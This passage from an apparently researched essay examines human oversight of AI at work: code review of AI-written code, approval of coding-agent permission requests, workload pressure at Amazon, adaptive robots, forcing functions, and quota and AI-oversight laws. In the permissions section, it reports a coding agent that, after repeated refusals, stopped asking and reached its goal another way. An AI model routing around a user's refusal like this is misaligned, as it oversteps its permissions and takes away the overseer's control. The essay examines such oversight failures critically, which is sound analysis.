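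Newman and colleagues also asked respondents whether particular problems had become more or less common since their coworkers began writing code with AI. The remaining respondents in each row reported no change.

| Problem | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
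| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| A change merged without a review the respondent had wanted to give | 19% | 14% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Interviewees attributed much of the burden of code review to authors who submit code they don't understand. One reviewer asked authors why they had done something and was told "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another, whose comments went straight into the authors' coding agents, felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". This reviewer resembled Doctorow's reverse centaur, correcting a machine through a colleague who added little. Among survey respondents, 56% found review more mentally draining than before, while 24% disagreed. Most (62%) also agreed that review felt less like a chance to mentor others, while 19% disagreed. This matters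 if junior developers learn to recognise bad code through review.

The evidence that review has become shallower is stronger than the evidence that people skip it. Interviewees described changes being merged before anyone had looked at them properly, but the small rise in the table could be due to chance. People may also underreport skipped reviews, because a reviewer who never sees a pull request may not know that it merged. One interviewee said this usually becomes clear only in hindsight.

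Of all respondents, 82% had tried using AI to review code, and among those who rated its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet none of the four measures of AI review that Newman and colleagues tested was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. People who had used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who had not. A heavy workload may have led them to try AI, so this does not show that AI review saves no time, but an employer should not expect AI review alone to clear the backlog. After relying on AI, 46% of respondents felt at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Newman and colleagues found helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but none for this one.

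Respondents also picked the two practices that had helped most with review in general. The most common choices were expecting authors to check their own work before submitting it (27%), telling reviewers what the author intended (26%), writing down unwritten knowledge about the code (19%) and having management encourage review (16%). These percentages partly reflect how many people had come across each practice. Only 12% had used or seen training or knowledge-sharing sessions on review, but 10% put them in their top two. If people chose only from practices they knew, about five in six of those who knew the sessions chose them. Newman and colleagues point out that a practice people find helpful may still not improve reviews. Having authors check their own work could save reviewers time, but the survey did not measure time saved or show whether teams catch more faults as a result.

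### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, change a file or open something outside the project. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer these requests, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions.

In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely when an agent requests permission to write or delete something or to gain wider powers over the computer, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Many would never grant access to sensitive data. But a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another had three hours to deliver something and said they read none of what the agent produced,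 only testing whether it worked. Another interviewee said that having to click a button every ten seconds defeats the purpose of an agent that is supposed to save time.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than a considered preference. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions, so they could treat hurried clicks as standing consent and stop prompting the user about the actions that the user had stopped reading about. The same feedback loop arises when developers retrain a model on the decisions of people who already defer to it.

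It is sometimes reasonable to watch an agent less closely, though. About a third of respondents do so once it has proved reliable, and several interviewees did so because the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can do little damage. An approval log would look much the same whether the user was tired, rushed or rightly confident.

Refusing an agent's request does not always prevent what the user objected to. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. Agents often look for alternatives when a step is blocked. This is useful if the user objected only to that step, but it is a problem if they objected to the whole approach, because the refusal then changes the method but not the outcome.

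### Programmers who compared their work to a warehouse

In May 2025, The New York Times reported that some Amazon programmers thought their jobs had begun to resemble warehouse work. Three engineers told the newspaper that managers had pushed them to use AI while raising output goals and tightening deadlines (Landymore, *Amazon Programmers Say What Happened After Turn to AI Was Dark*). One said his team was about half the size it had been a year earlier but still had to produce as much code. Another had a few days to build website features that used to take several weeks, with less time to consult colleagues.

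Jacobs reports in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* that AI use was technically optional, but engineers said they needed it to meet goals that affected their performance reviews. Jacobs also wrote that "teams" had been cut in half, while Landymore mentions only one engineer's team, which shows how easily one person's experience can be retold as a trend.

Coding tools resemble Amazon's warehouse robots in at least one way, since they have taken over much of the writing and left programmers with more reading, much as the robots took over the walking and left pickers with more reaching. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who does not work for Amazon, told the Times that reading code is less fun than writing it and becomes most of the job with these tools. On his site, Willison (2025) added that he had taken about 15 years to get over his dislike of reading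 other people's code. Part of the complaint may therefore come from having to learn a hard skill quickly, and that part could fade with practice.

Some other developers "welcome the shift", according to the newspaper's summary, which Haldar quotes in *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* Some managers argued that AI frees engineers from tedious tasks for more interesting work, and Willison called the tools "a gift from heaven" for anyone who needs to turn an idea into a quick prototype. The tools may be quite useful to someone who spends the day trying out ideas, even if they leave a colleague checking code all day.

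Amazon replied that it regularly reviews whether teams have enough staff and would keep adapting how it uses generative AI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told shareholders that an AI assistant had saved the equivalent of 4,500 years of developers' time by speeding up upgrades to old applications. Programmers are glad to lose tedious work like this, but the saving does not show whether engineers building new features have enough time to check them.

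In March 2026, The Guardian reported similar complaints from more than half a dozen current and former Amazon corporate employees. They said that the company's push to use AI was hurting productivity and that it tracked their use of AI, according to beSpacific's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*. In Gizmodo's *Amazon Employees Say AI Is Just Increasing Workload*, Amazon responded that The Guardian had drawn broad conclusions from a few interviews and that employees were spending less time on rote work. Amazon's criticism of the sample is fair, since it has hundreds of thousands of corporate staff, but it gave no figures for its own claim in the statement Gizmodo quotes.

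### Longer task lists without an order from above

Workloads can grow even when managers don't demand more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Ranganathan and Ye's Harvard Business Review article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), is based on two days of observation a week, the company's internal messages and more than 40 interviews.

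Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked at more hours of the day. Product managers and designers began to write code, and engineers then had to correct it and coach the colleagues who wrote it. People sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks, which felt more like chatting than working but removed many of the day's natural pauses. They also ran several AI tasks at once and had to keep checking on them. As more people worked this way, everyone came to expect faster work, although nobody had ordered it.

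Here the workers themselves set the faster pace, partly because they found the work rewarding. This complicates the view that software mainly transmits an employer's targets. Still, an employer can easily turn voluntary extra work into the new standard, and someone who joins a year later may never learn that it was once optional. Ranganathan and Ye warn that overwork could impair judgement and lead to more errors. That is plausible, but their article includes no measurements of either.

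In an interview with Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, Ye said the biggest surprise was that people's answers depended on the moment they had in mind. When they talked about prompting and experimenting, they described momentum and new abilities. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. The same person could therefore respond very differently to a survey that asks whether an AI tool is helpful and one that asks how the past month has been.

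Several surveys from autumn 2026 suggest that these pressures are common:

| Survey | Who commissioned or ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People in the technology industry | Web Summit, a conference organiser | 59% said AI had increased their workload |
| UK employees | Owl Labs, which sells video-meeting equipment | 57% faced higher expectations of output because of AI |
| 1,068 US workers in computer-based jobs | Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software | 46% of AI users were expected to handle more |

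The first result comes from Constantin's *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds* (2026), the second from Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026), and the third from EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*. The questions measure different things, since a person can face higher expectations without a heavier workload if AI does the extra work. The populations also differ. In the US poll, 79% of respondents used AI at work, so the 46% is about 36% of everyone polled. Only 26% of the AI users said they spent the time they saved on additional tasks. All three organisations also benefit from public interest in how work is changing.

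Activity records are consistent with what workers say. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring work on computers, analysed the activity of 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations over three years. After people adopted AI, email rose by 104% and messaging by 145%, according to Gizmodo, while time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9%, according to Fortune (2026). The reports differ on whether the email figure refers to time or to the number of emails. More importantly, people may take up AI when their jobs are already growing, such as after a promotion or at the start of a big project. Comparing the same people before and after adoption would then count work that was coming anyway as an effect of AI.

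These surveys and records cover people who work at computers, not nurses who have to respond to an AI system's alerts or pickers whose next shelf arrives automatically. The closest evidence for pickers is Kowalski's survey, in which robots did not raise productivity standards at one retailer, and the online posts in which some Amazon workers reported much higher pick rates. Nurses and pickers usually cannot add tasks out of enthusiasm as a product manager can, so any increase in their work is more likely to come from the employer.

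### Incidents compared with what workers wanted

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers about tasks they knew well. For each task, the workers rated what an AI system should be like on 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. The researchers then compared these preferences with press reports of workplace AI incidents and concluded that misalignment caused 83% of them.

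De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call a system misaligned when it performed a task with traits that differed from those workers would have preferred. This definition leaves out the preferences of other people the system serves or affects. For example, Amazon's software fired delivery drivers largely based on punctuality, without allowing for traffic or weather. The researchers count this as misalignment because human resources staff in the survey wanted explainable systems for such work, and Amazon's was fast instead. Nobody asked the drivers what they wanted, though they suffered most of the harm.

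The 83% is based on 214 workplace incidents, far fewer than the 1,524 incident reports mentioned in the abstract. The researchers started with 1,256 incidents in a public database, found that 286 had happened at work, and could match 214 of those to tasks in the survey. They judged that misalignment had contributed to 179 of the 214. The surveyed workers did not assess any of the incidents, and most had probably never used the systems involved.

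OpenAI's GPT-5 made most of these judgements. It decided which incidents had happened at work, which tasks they involved, which traits the system had shown, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait. Two researchers checked samples of 100 incidents, and their agreement with GPT-5 was high (0.85 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But for the tasks and traits, the researchers saw GPT-5's answers before saying whether they agreed. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people matched an AI system's labels about twice as often when they could see them, so this check may overstate how reliable GPT-5's labels are. For two of the three steps, the researchers also tested the revised instructions on the same 100 incidents they had used to revise them.

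Another problem is that an incident counts if it shows a mismatch on just one of the 12 pairs of traits. If each pair had an independent 14% chance of seeming to fit an incident, about 84% of incidents would fit at least one. The most common mismatch was a "basic" system when workers wanted a "precise" one, which describes almost any AI mistake. There is also no comparison with systems that caused no incident. If most of those are also less precise or explainable than workers would like, a mismatch does little to predict an incident.

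Lawyers wanted practical systems for research but got imaginative ones that invented court cases. No incident arose because a system was more explainable or more open to challenge than workers wanted. This fits the idea that overseers need to be able to question a system, though such incidents might be less likely to make the news.

The researchers also attributed about three-quarters of the misaligned tasks to developers. That figure is weaker still, because it rests on the preferences of 197 developers who generally had not built the systems. It shows that developers and workers often want different things, particularly when there is a trade-off between speed and explanation, but it does not show who decided how a particular system would behave.

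### What people can judge about their own vigilance

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents said it had become harder to keep up with reviews, but the true share depends on who chose to respond. If developers who felt this way were twice as likely to answer as the rest, it would be about 39%. If they were half as likely, because they were too busy for surveys, it would be about 72%. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who ignored their comments, whereas survey respondents said both had become less common. Both accounts may be accurate for different people, since the interviewees mostly had the heaviest review loads and many worked in older code that AI handles badly.

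Fear affects who speaks up. The Guardian's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their careers, and more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed an open letter about AI in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The signatories were fewer than one in a thousand of the company's 1.53 million employees. Those who didn't sign may have been content, afraid or uninterested in open letters.

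Workers are good at reporting pressure, such as feeling rushed during a review, because they experience it directly. They are much worse at judging their own vigilance, because they can't remember errors they never noticed. Even when asked whether a review was as thorough as they wanted, reviewers are comparing it only with their own standard. If that standard slips over several months, their answers can improve while their reviews get worse.

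Answers about attention can be inconsistent within a single survey. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully, and 21% approve them by default. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. An attentive user would do the same if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment by Yan, which they also cite, is a better test. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and most of the actions that exceeded what the agent should have done went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

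Self-reports about speed are unreliable too. A study by Becker and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced developers working on familiar code, even though the developers believed they were working faster. Newer tools may well save time, but the study is a reason for caution about the 68% who thought AI had sped up their reviews.

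Records can also mislead, particularly when people know they are being watched. Some Amazon employees told reporters that colleagues were running unnecessary AI tasks to show managers high usage, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Anyone using those records to measure how far staff had adapted to AI would mistake the extra tasks for enthusiasm.

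Workers' accounts match the records most closely on workload. Reviewers say they have more to review and review it less thoroughly, which fits the measured falls in human review at the company that ordered its engineers to double output. The records of open-source projects are less consistent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. This finding and the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported could both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues see them as opposites. Yu and colleagues measured how reviewers behaved during a review, not whether a change was reviewed, so more changes could be getting a review while each review becomes more lenient.

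Agarwal and colleagues find that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who asked the agent to write the code counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40% of the agent-written pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 22%. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey rated authors' checks of their own submissions as the most helpful practice, but they meant a check done before a colleague's review. When nobody else looks at the code, that check has to catch every problem, and the developer doing it may be one of those who cannot explain what the agent wrote.

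## Tested remedies and legal duties

Most of the employers described so far changed the worker or the procedure rather than the system. Some engineers have instead built robots that estimate how a person wants to work and adjust their own plans to match.

### A robot that gives up the lead, or takes it back

At the University of Waterloo in Canada, Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues (2022), in *Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes*, designed a robot that shares a job with one person, such as placing coloured blocks in a set order. Either partner can choose tasks or assign them to the other. The robot keeps an estimate of how much the person prefers to follow, p_f, which runs from 0 (wants to lead) to 1 (wants to follow) and starts at around 0.8. It also estimates how often the person makes mistakes, p_e, starting at around 0.2. It then repeats four steps:

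1. It records what the person does, such as picking up a block it has set out for them, leaving the block in the tray, or placing a wrong one.
2. It updates both estimates according to how well each possible value explains those actions.
3. It divides the remaining tasks so that the larger of the two partners' total costs is as small as possible.
4. It works out an order for the tasks and carries out its next one.

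The costs in the third step determine who leads. Leaving aside a penalty for taking back a task already handed over, they are:

cost of giving the person a task = p_f × t_h + (1 − p_f) × c_f

cost of the robot doing it = t_r + p_e × c_e

Here t_h and t_r are the times the person and the robot would take, c_f is a penalty for directing someone who would rather lead, and c_e is a penalty for leaving an error-prone person undirected. Suppose the one remaining block would take the person 10 seconds and the robot 20, with c_f set to 40 and c_e to 30. At the starting estimates, the cost is 16 if the robot assigns the task to the person and 26 if it does the task itself, so it assigns the task. If the person keeps ignoring assignments and p_f falls to 0.2, the costs become 34 and 26, and the robot does the task itself. If the person also starts making mistakes and p_e rises to 0.6, the second cost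 rises to 38 and the robot goes back to giving instructions. A person who wants to lead can therefore do so only while the robot rates their work as accurate enough.

A simulated person who mostly preferred to lead made fewer mistakes with a robot that adapted to their preference and accuracy than with one that ignored both. But the job took 6 to 8% longer with the adaptive robot when the person's error rate was 10% or 40%. The adaptive robot saved time, about 14%, only when the error rate was 80%.

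*Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the method on 48 people, nearly all students. Before the test, the experimenter checked the method on a physical robot by acting out different kinds of worker. Each participant had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern of 20 blocks, then rebuilt it from a partial copy, once alone and three times with the robot. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the robot than alone. Physical demand did not fall significantly, probably because the robot was slow and participants placed most of the blocks. When working alone, 28 people made at least one mistake, compared with 3 to 12 on each of the patterns they built with the robot.

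The study does not show that adapting to people produced these benefits. Everyone worked alone first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, and nobody worked with a robot that did not adapt. The clearest finding is that 37 of the 48 participants wanted to lead, entirely or slightly, while seven wanted to follow. The Rotterdam pickers, by contrast, were more satisfied when they followed. People chose fewer tasks for themselves on the hardest pattern, so the same person may want to lead on an easy job and follow on a difficult one.

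The most telling detail for oversight is that the robot could reject a person's assignment in one step, while a person had to accept the robot's assignment on a tablet and then enter a second action to return it. The researchers made refusal harder for people on purpose, so that the robot could take back the lead from someone who was performing badly. They also assumed that the robot's decisions were always right, so the study could not test whether people would catch its mistakes.

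Other designs respond to refusal differently. In a simulated example from *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), the robot's estimate of the chance that the person would help fell to 25% after a single refusal, and the robot took over three of the five steps. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), an experiment with 51 people, the robot gave way to those who would not adapt and steered the others towards the method it had calculated to be best. This improved performance and kept trust high, but it also means the most accommodating workers do most of the adapting.

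People may value control even when it means more work. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), a robot either split 14 activities equally with the participant or took spoken requests such as "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one". Participants did 8.7 activities on average when they could make requests, instead of seven, but all but two preferred that version, citing control and predictability among their reasons.

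### Making people think before they agree

To help workers who check an AI system's advice, designers can add cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision to accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

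| When the AI was wrong about the ingredient to replace | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Advice with a forcing function | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing functions helped, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing bad advice. On the complete decision, which included the replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. Accuracy across all the meals did not improve either, because the AI was often right and the forcing functions did not help in those cases.

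People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The designs can also take up working time. A 30-second wait uses a sixth of a reviewer's time if they have three minutes per item. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people under a timer accepted faulty advice less often if they answered first, but they took about a third longer. If an employer adds such a step without reducing the workload, workers may simply rush another part of the job.

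Newer results are mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system proposed a plan and a draft, some with planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both, and some neither. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered only those questions accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than people who answered only the questions about changed steps, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions.

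In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the "assumptions" group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. Several other results in that analysis also run opposite to the raw figures, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the analysis would favour the questions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction. It did find that the questions did not significantly increase mental workload.

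Forcing functions can also fail in professional settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This suggests that employers can judge an explanation by whether it makes checking the answer easier than doing the work again. A loan officer may use an explanation that links to the document behind a score, but probably won't if checking it means redoing the whole assessment.

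Hiring experienced reviewers can reduce the errors caused by wrong AI suggestions, but it is not enough on its own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%.

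Several plausible measures are still only proposals. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody reads the same agent's code for months, hide known errors among real items to measure attention, or schedule regular unaided work to maintain skill. Amazon's job-rotation trial gives rotation some support, but it measured injuries and output, not missed errors. Rotation could also backfire, because reviewers who move on every few weeks have little time to learn where a particular system tends to fail. Newman and colleagues' survey identified the practices that developers rated most helpful, but those ratings do not measure how many faults each practice catches.

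### Workers in the design

Thomas Kochan, a professor of industrial relations at MIT, would involve workers much earlier. In a passage that Anway quotes, he argues that "technology and work design should be integrated". Otherwise engineers settle the design of the technology before anyone considers its effects on the people who will use it. Under Kochan's approach, pickers at an Amazon warehouse would have a say in how quickly racks arrive and what happens when a picker falls behind, before the company built these rules into its software.

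The argument for involving workers in design has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. Workers know about exceptions that designers miss, so involving them should produce a better system. They also bear costs that the employer may not count. In the model of who moves, participation would make the employer count more of the full cost of changing the worker. Participation need not lower output. In a study of British coal mining, a coal face where men shared tasks and pay came closer to its potential output than one where the work was divided. But those men were organising their work around existing machines, not designing new ones.

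Experiments have mostly measured a weaker kind of participation, in which people choose tasks within a system that is already built. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues' 2022 paper cites two studies in which having a say over tasks significantly improved people's opinion of working with a robot. This is evidence that workers prefer to be consulted, but it doesn't show that consulted workers catch more errors or suffer fewer injuries. To test Kochan's proposal, a company could let workers help design the system at some randomly chosen sites, install the standard version at others, and compare injuries, output and missed errors after a year.

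Consultation can also be a formality. Amazon's managers could give feedback on the staffing software while the company's planners worked towards stricter enforcement. Workers who can advise but not delay a launch have less influence than the miners who proposed their own staffing with union support.

### Laws on warehouse quotas

California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since January 2022, was the first US state law aimed at warehouse quotas. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. These employers must give workers a written description of each quota and of the discipline they could face for missing it. Workers do not have to meet a quota that prevents them from taking required breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety law. If they believe a quota has prevented any of these, they can request 90 days of their own speed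 data. The law presumes retaliation if the employer punishes them within 90 days of a request or complaint.

The law therefore limits the pace of work only indirectly. It sets no maximum speed, so a quota of 300 items an hour can be legal if the worker still gets every break and no safety rule forbids it. It also has no provision for checking items, so a picker who slows down to inspect a damaged one is protected only if the inspection is a matter of safety.

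In June 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations, or about $100 each, for failing to give workers at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands, written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas because it judged workers against their peers. But if software flags the slowest workers, they have a target in practice, and it is harder to know in advance than a fixed number. The fine shows that the state will enforce the duty to disclose, but not whether the law has reduced work speed or injuries. Comparing injury rates in California with those in similar states before and after 2022 would better test the effect on injuries.

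New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. New York went further with its Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, which took effect in June 2025. It requires large warehouse employers to have an ergonomist assess jobs for risks of musculoskeletal injury, including a rapid pace, and to involve workers in the programme. The act comes closest to what Amazon's Soteria analysts wanted, because it treats speed as a possible hazard.

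State legislation on automated management deals more directly with deference. California's Senate Bill 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human reviewer would also have had to examine other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements were so broad that they would cover harmless tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has forbidden discriminatory uses. The Illinois notice gives workers no power to correct the system.

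### European duties to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires firms that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

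These duties do not yet apply, so there can be no evidence yet of how they work in practice. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as employment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's coverage of workplace systems depends on the list. It includes software that evaluates workers' performance, decides on dismissal, or allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. The underwriting software at the loan desk would also count, because the list covers credit scoring. Staffing software that moves people purely by headcount might not count, because it ignores their traits, even though that was one of the Amazon managers' complaints. Coding agents are not listed, even where a reviewer has almost no time to read the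 code they write.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but making overseers aware of their tendency to defer to software is a modest aim. The radiologists and pathologists in the experiments presumably knew that software could be wrong. The Act also sets no limit on how many items an overseer must handle. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but a firm could read it to mean a training course and a help desk.

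The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for a narrower group, people who get work through apps such as delivery and ride-hailing services. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the authority to override the systems' decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, and must evaluate the systems' effects with workers' representatives at least every two years. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so its effects are still unknown. The directive would not protect a warehouse picker or a hospital reviewer in ordinary employment.

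The table sets these measures against the four things an overseer needs.

| Measure | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that adapts its lead | May reduce mental load | No test of whether people catch its errors | Not tested | Partial, since the robot can take back the lead |
| Deciding before seeing advice | Uses more | Adds none | Keeps people practising | Unchanged |
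| Questions about an AI plan | Uses some | Points to weak assumptions | Not tested | Unchanged |
| Worker participation | Can address workload | Can draw on workers' knowledge | Depends on the design | Strong only if workers can refuse |
| California's quota law | Protects breaks, not checking | Quotas and own speed data | None | Some protection for complaints |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Only if "support" includes it | Required | Training required | Required |
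| Platform Work Directive | Enough staff required | Reasons for important decisions | Training required | Override protected from discipline |

The remedies and legal duties covered here do least to give reviewers enough time. The best-tested measure takes up more of their time, and the only rule here that directly addresses staffing for oversight applies to platforms. Without waiting for a law, an employer could limit the number of items each reviewer handles and let the queue grow when more come in than the limit allows.

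### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that duties of this kind work at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. By relying on this oversight anyway, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong, as in Elish's crumple zone. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

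Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A firm can try to avoid the restriction by having someone approve each decision. But EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that token approval does not count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a log records only the approval, a regulator would find it hard to tell whether the person had considered the decision.

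Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system rather than on the reviewer who later has to correct it.

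One reply to Green is that better design can improve oversight, as Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest. Green can accept this, because the proposal asks for such evidence. The results are also not very reassuring, since even with forcing, people given wrong advice did much worse than people with no AI. A stronger reply is that review before adoption cannot replace checks on individual cases. A system might predict recovery times well on average, but an agency would still need someone to notice the patient who cannot yet climb the stairs. Agencies would then use Green's approach to decide which systems to allow and what conditions reviewers need, and the reviewers would handle the exceptions.

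The proposal is also harder to apply to private employers, which do not need public approval to install scheduling software. Bargaining with a union or works council might serve a similar purpose for workers, but patients and loan applicants would not be represented, so a regulator would have to do the review for them.

Defenders of a human-oversight duty can also argue that people can enforce it. The naviHealth case supports both sides. UnitedHealth's defence is that its software was only a guide, the kind of reassurance that worries Green. But the patients' contract claim survived because the insurer's plan documents had promised that clinicians would make the decisions. Without that promise, the families' case would have been weaker. To win, they still have to show what the clinicians were really free to decide.
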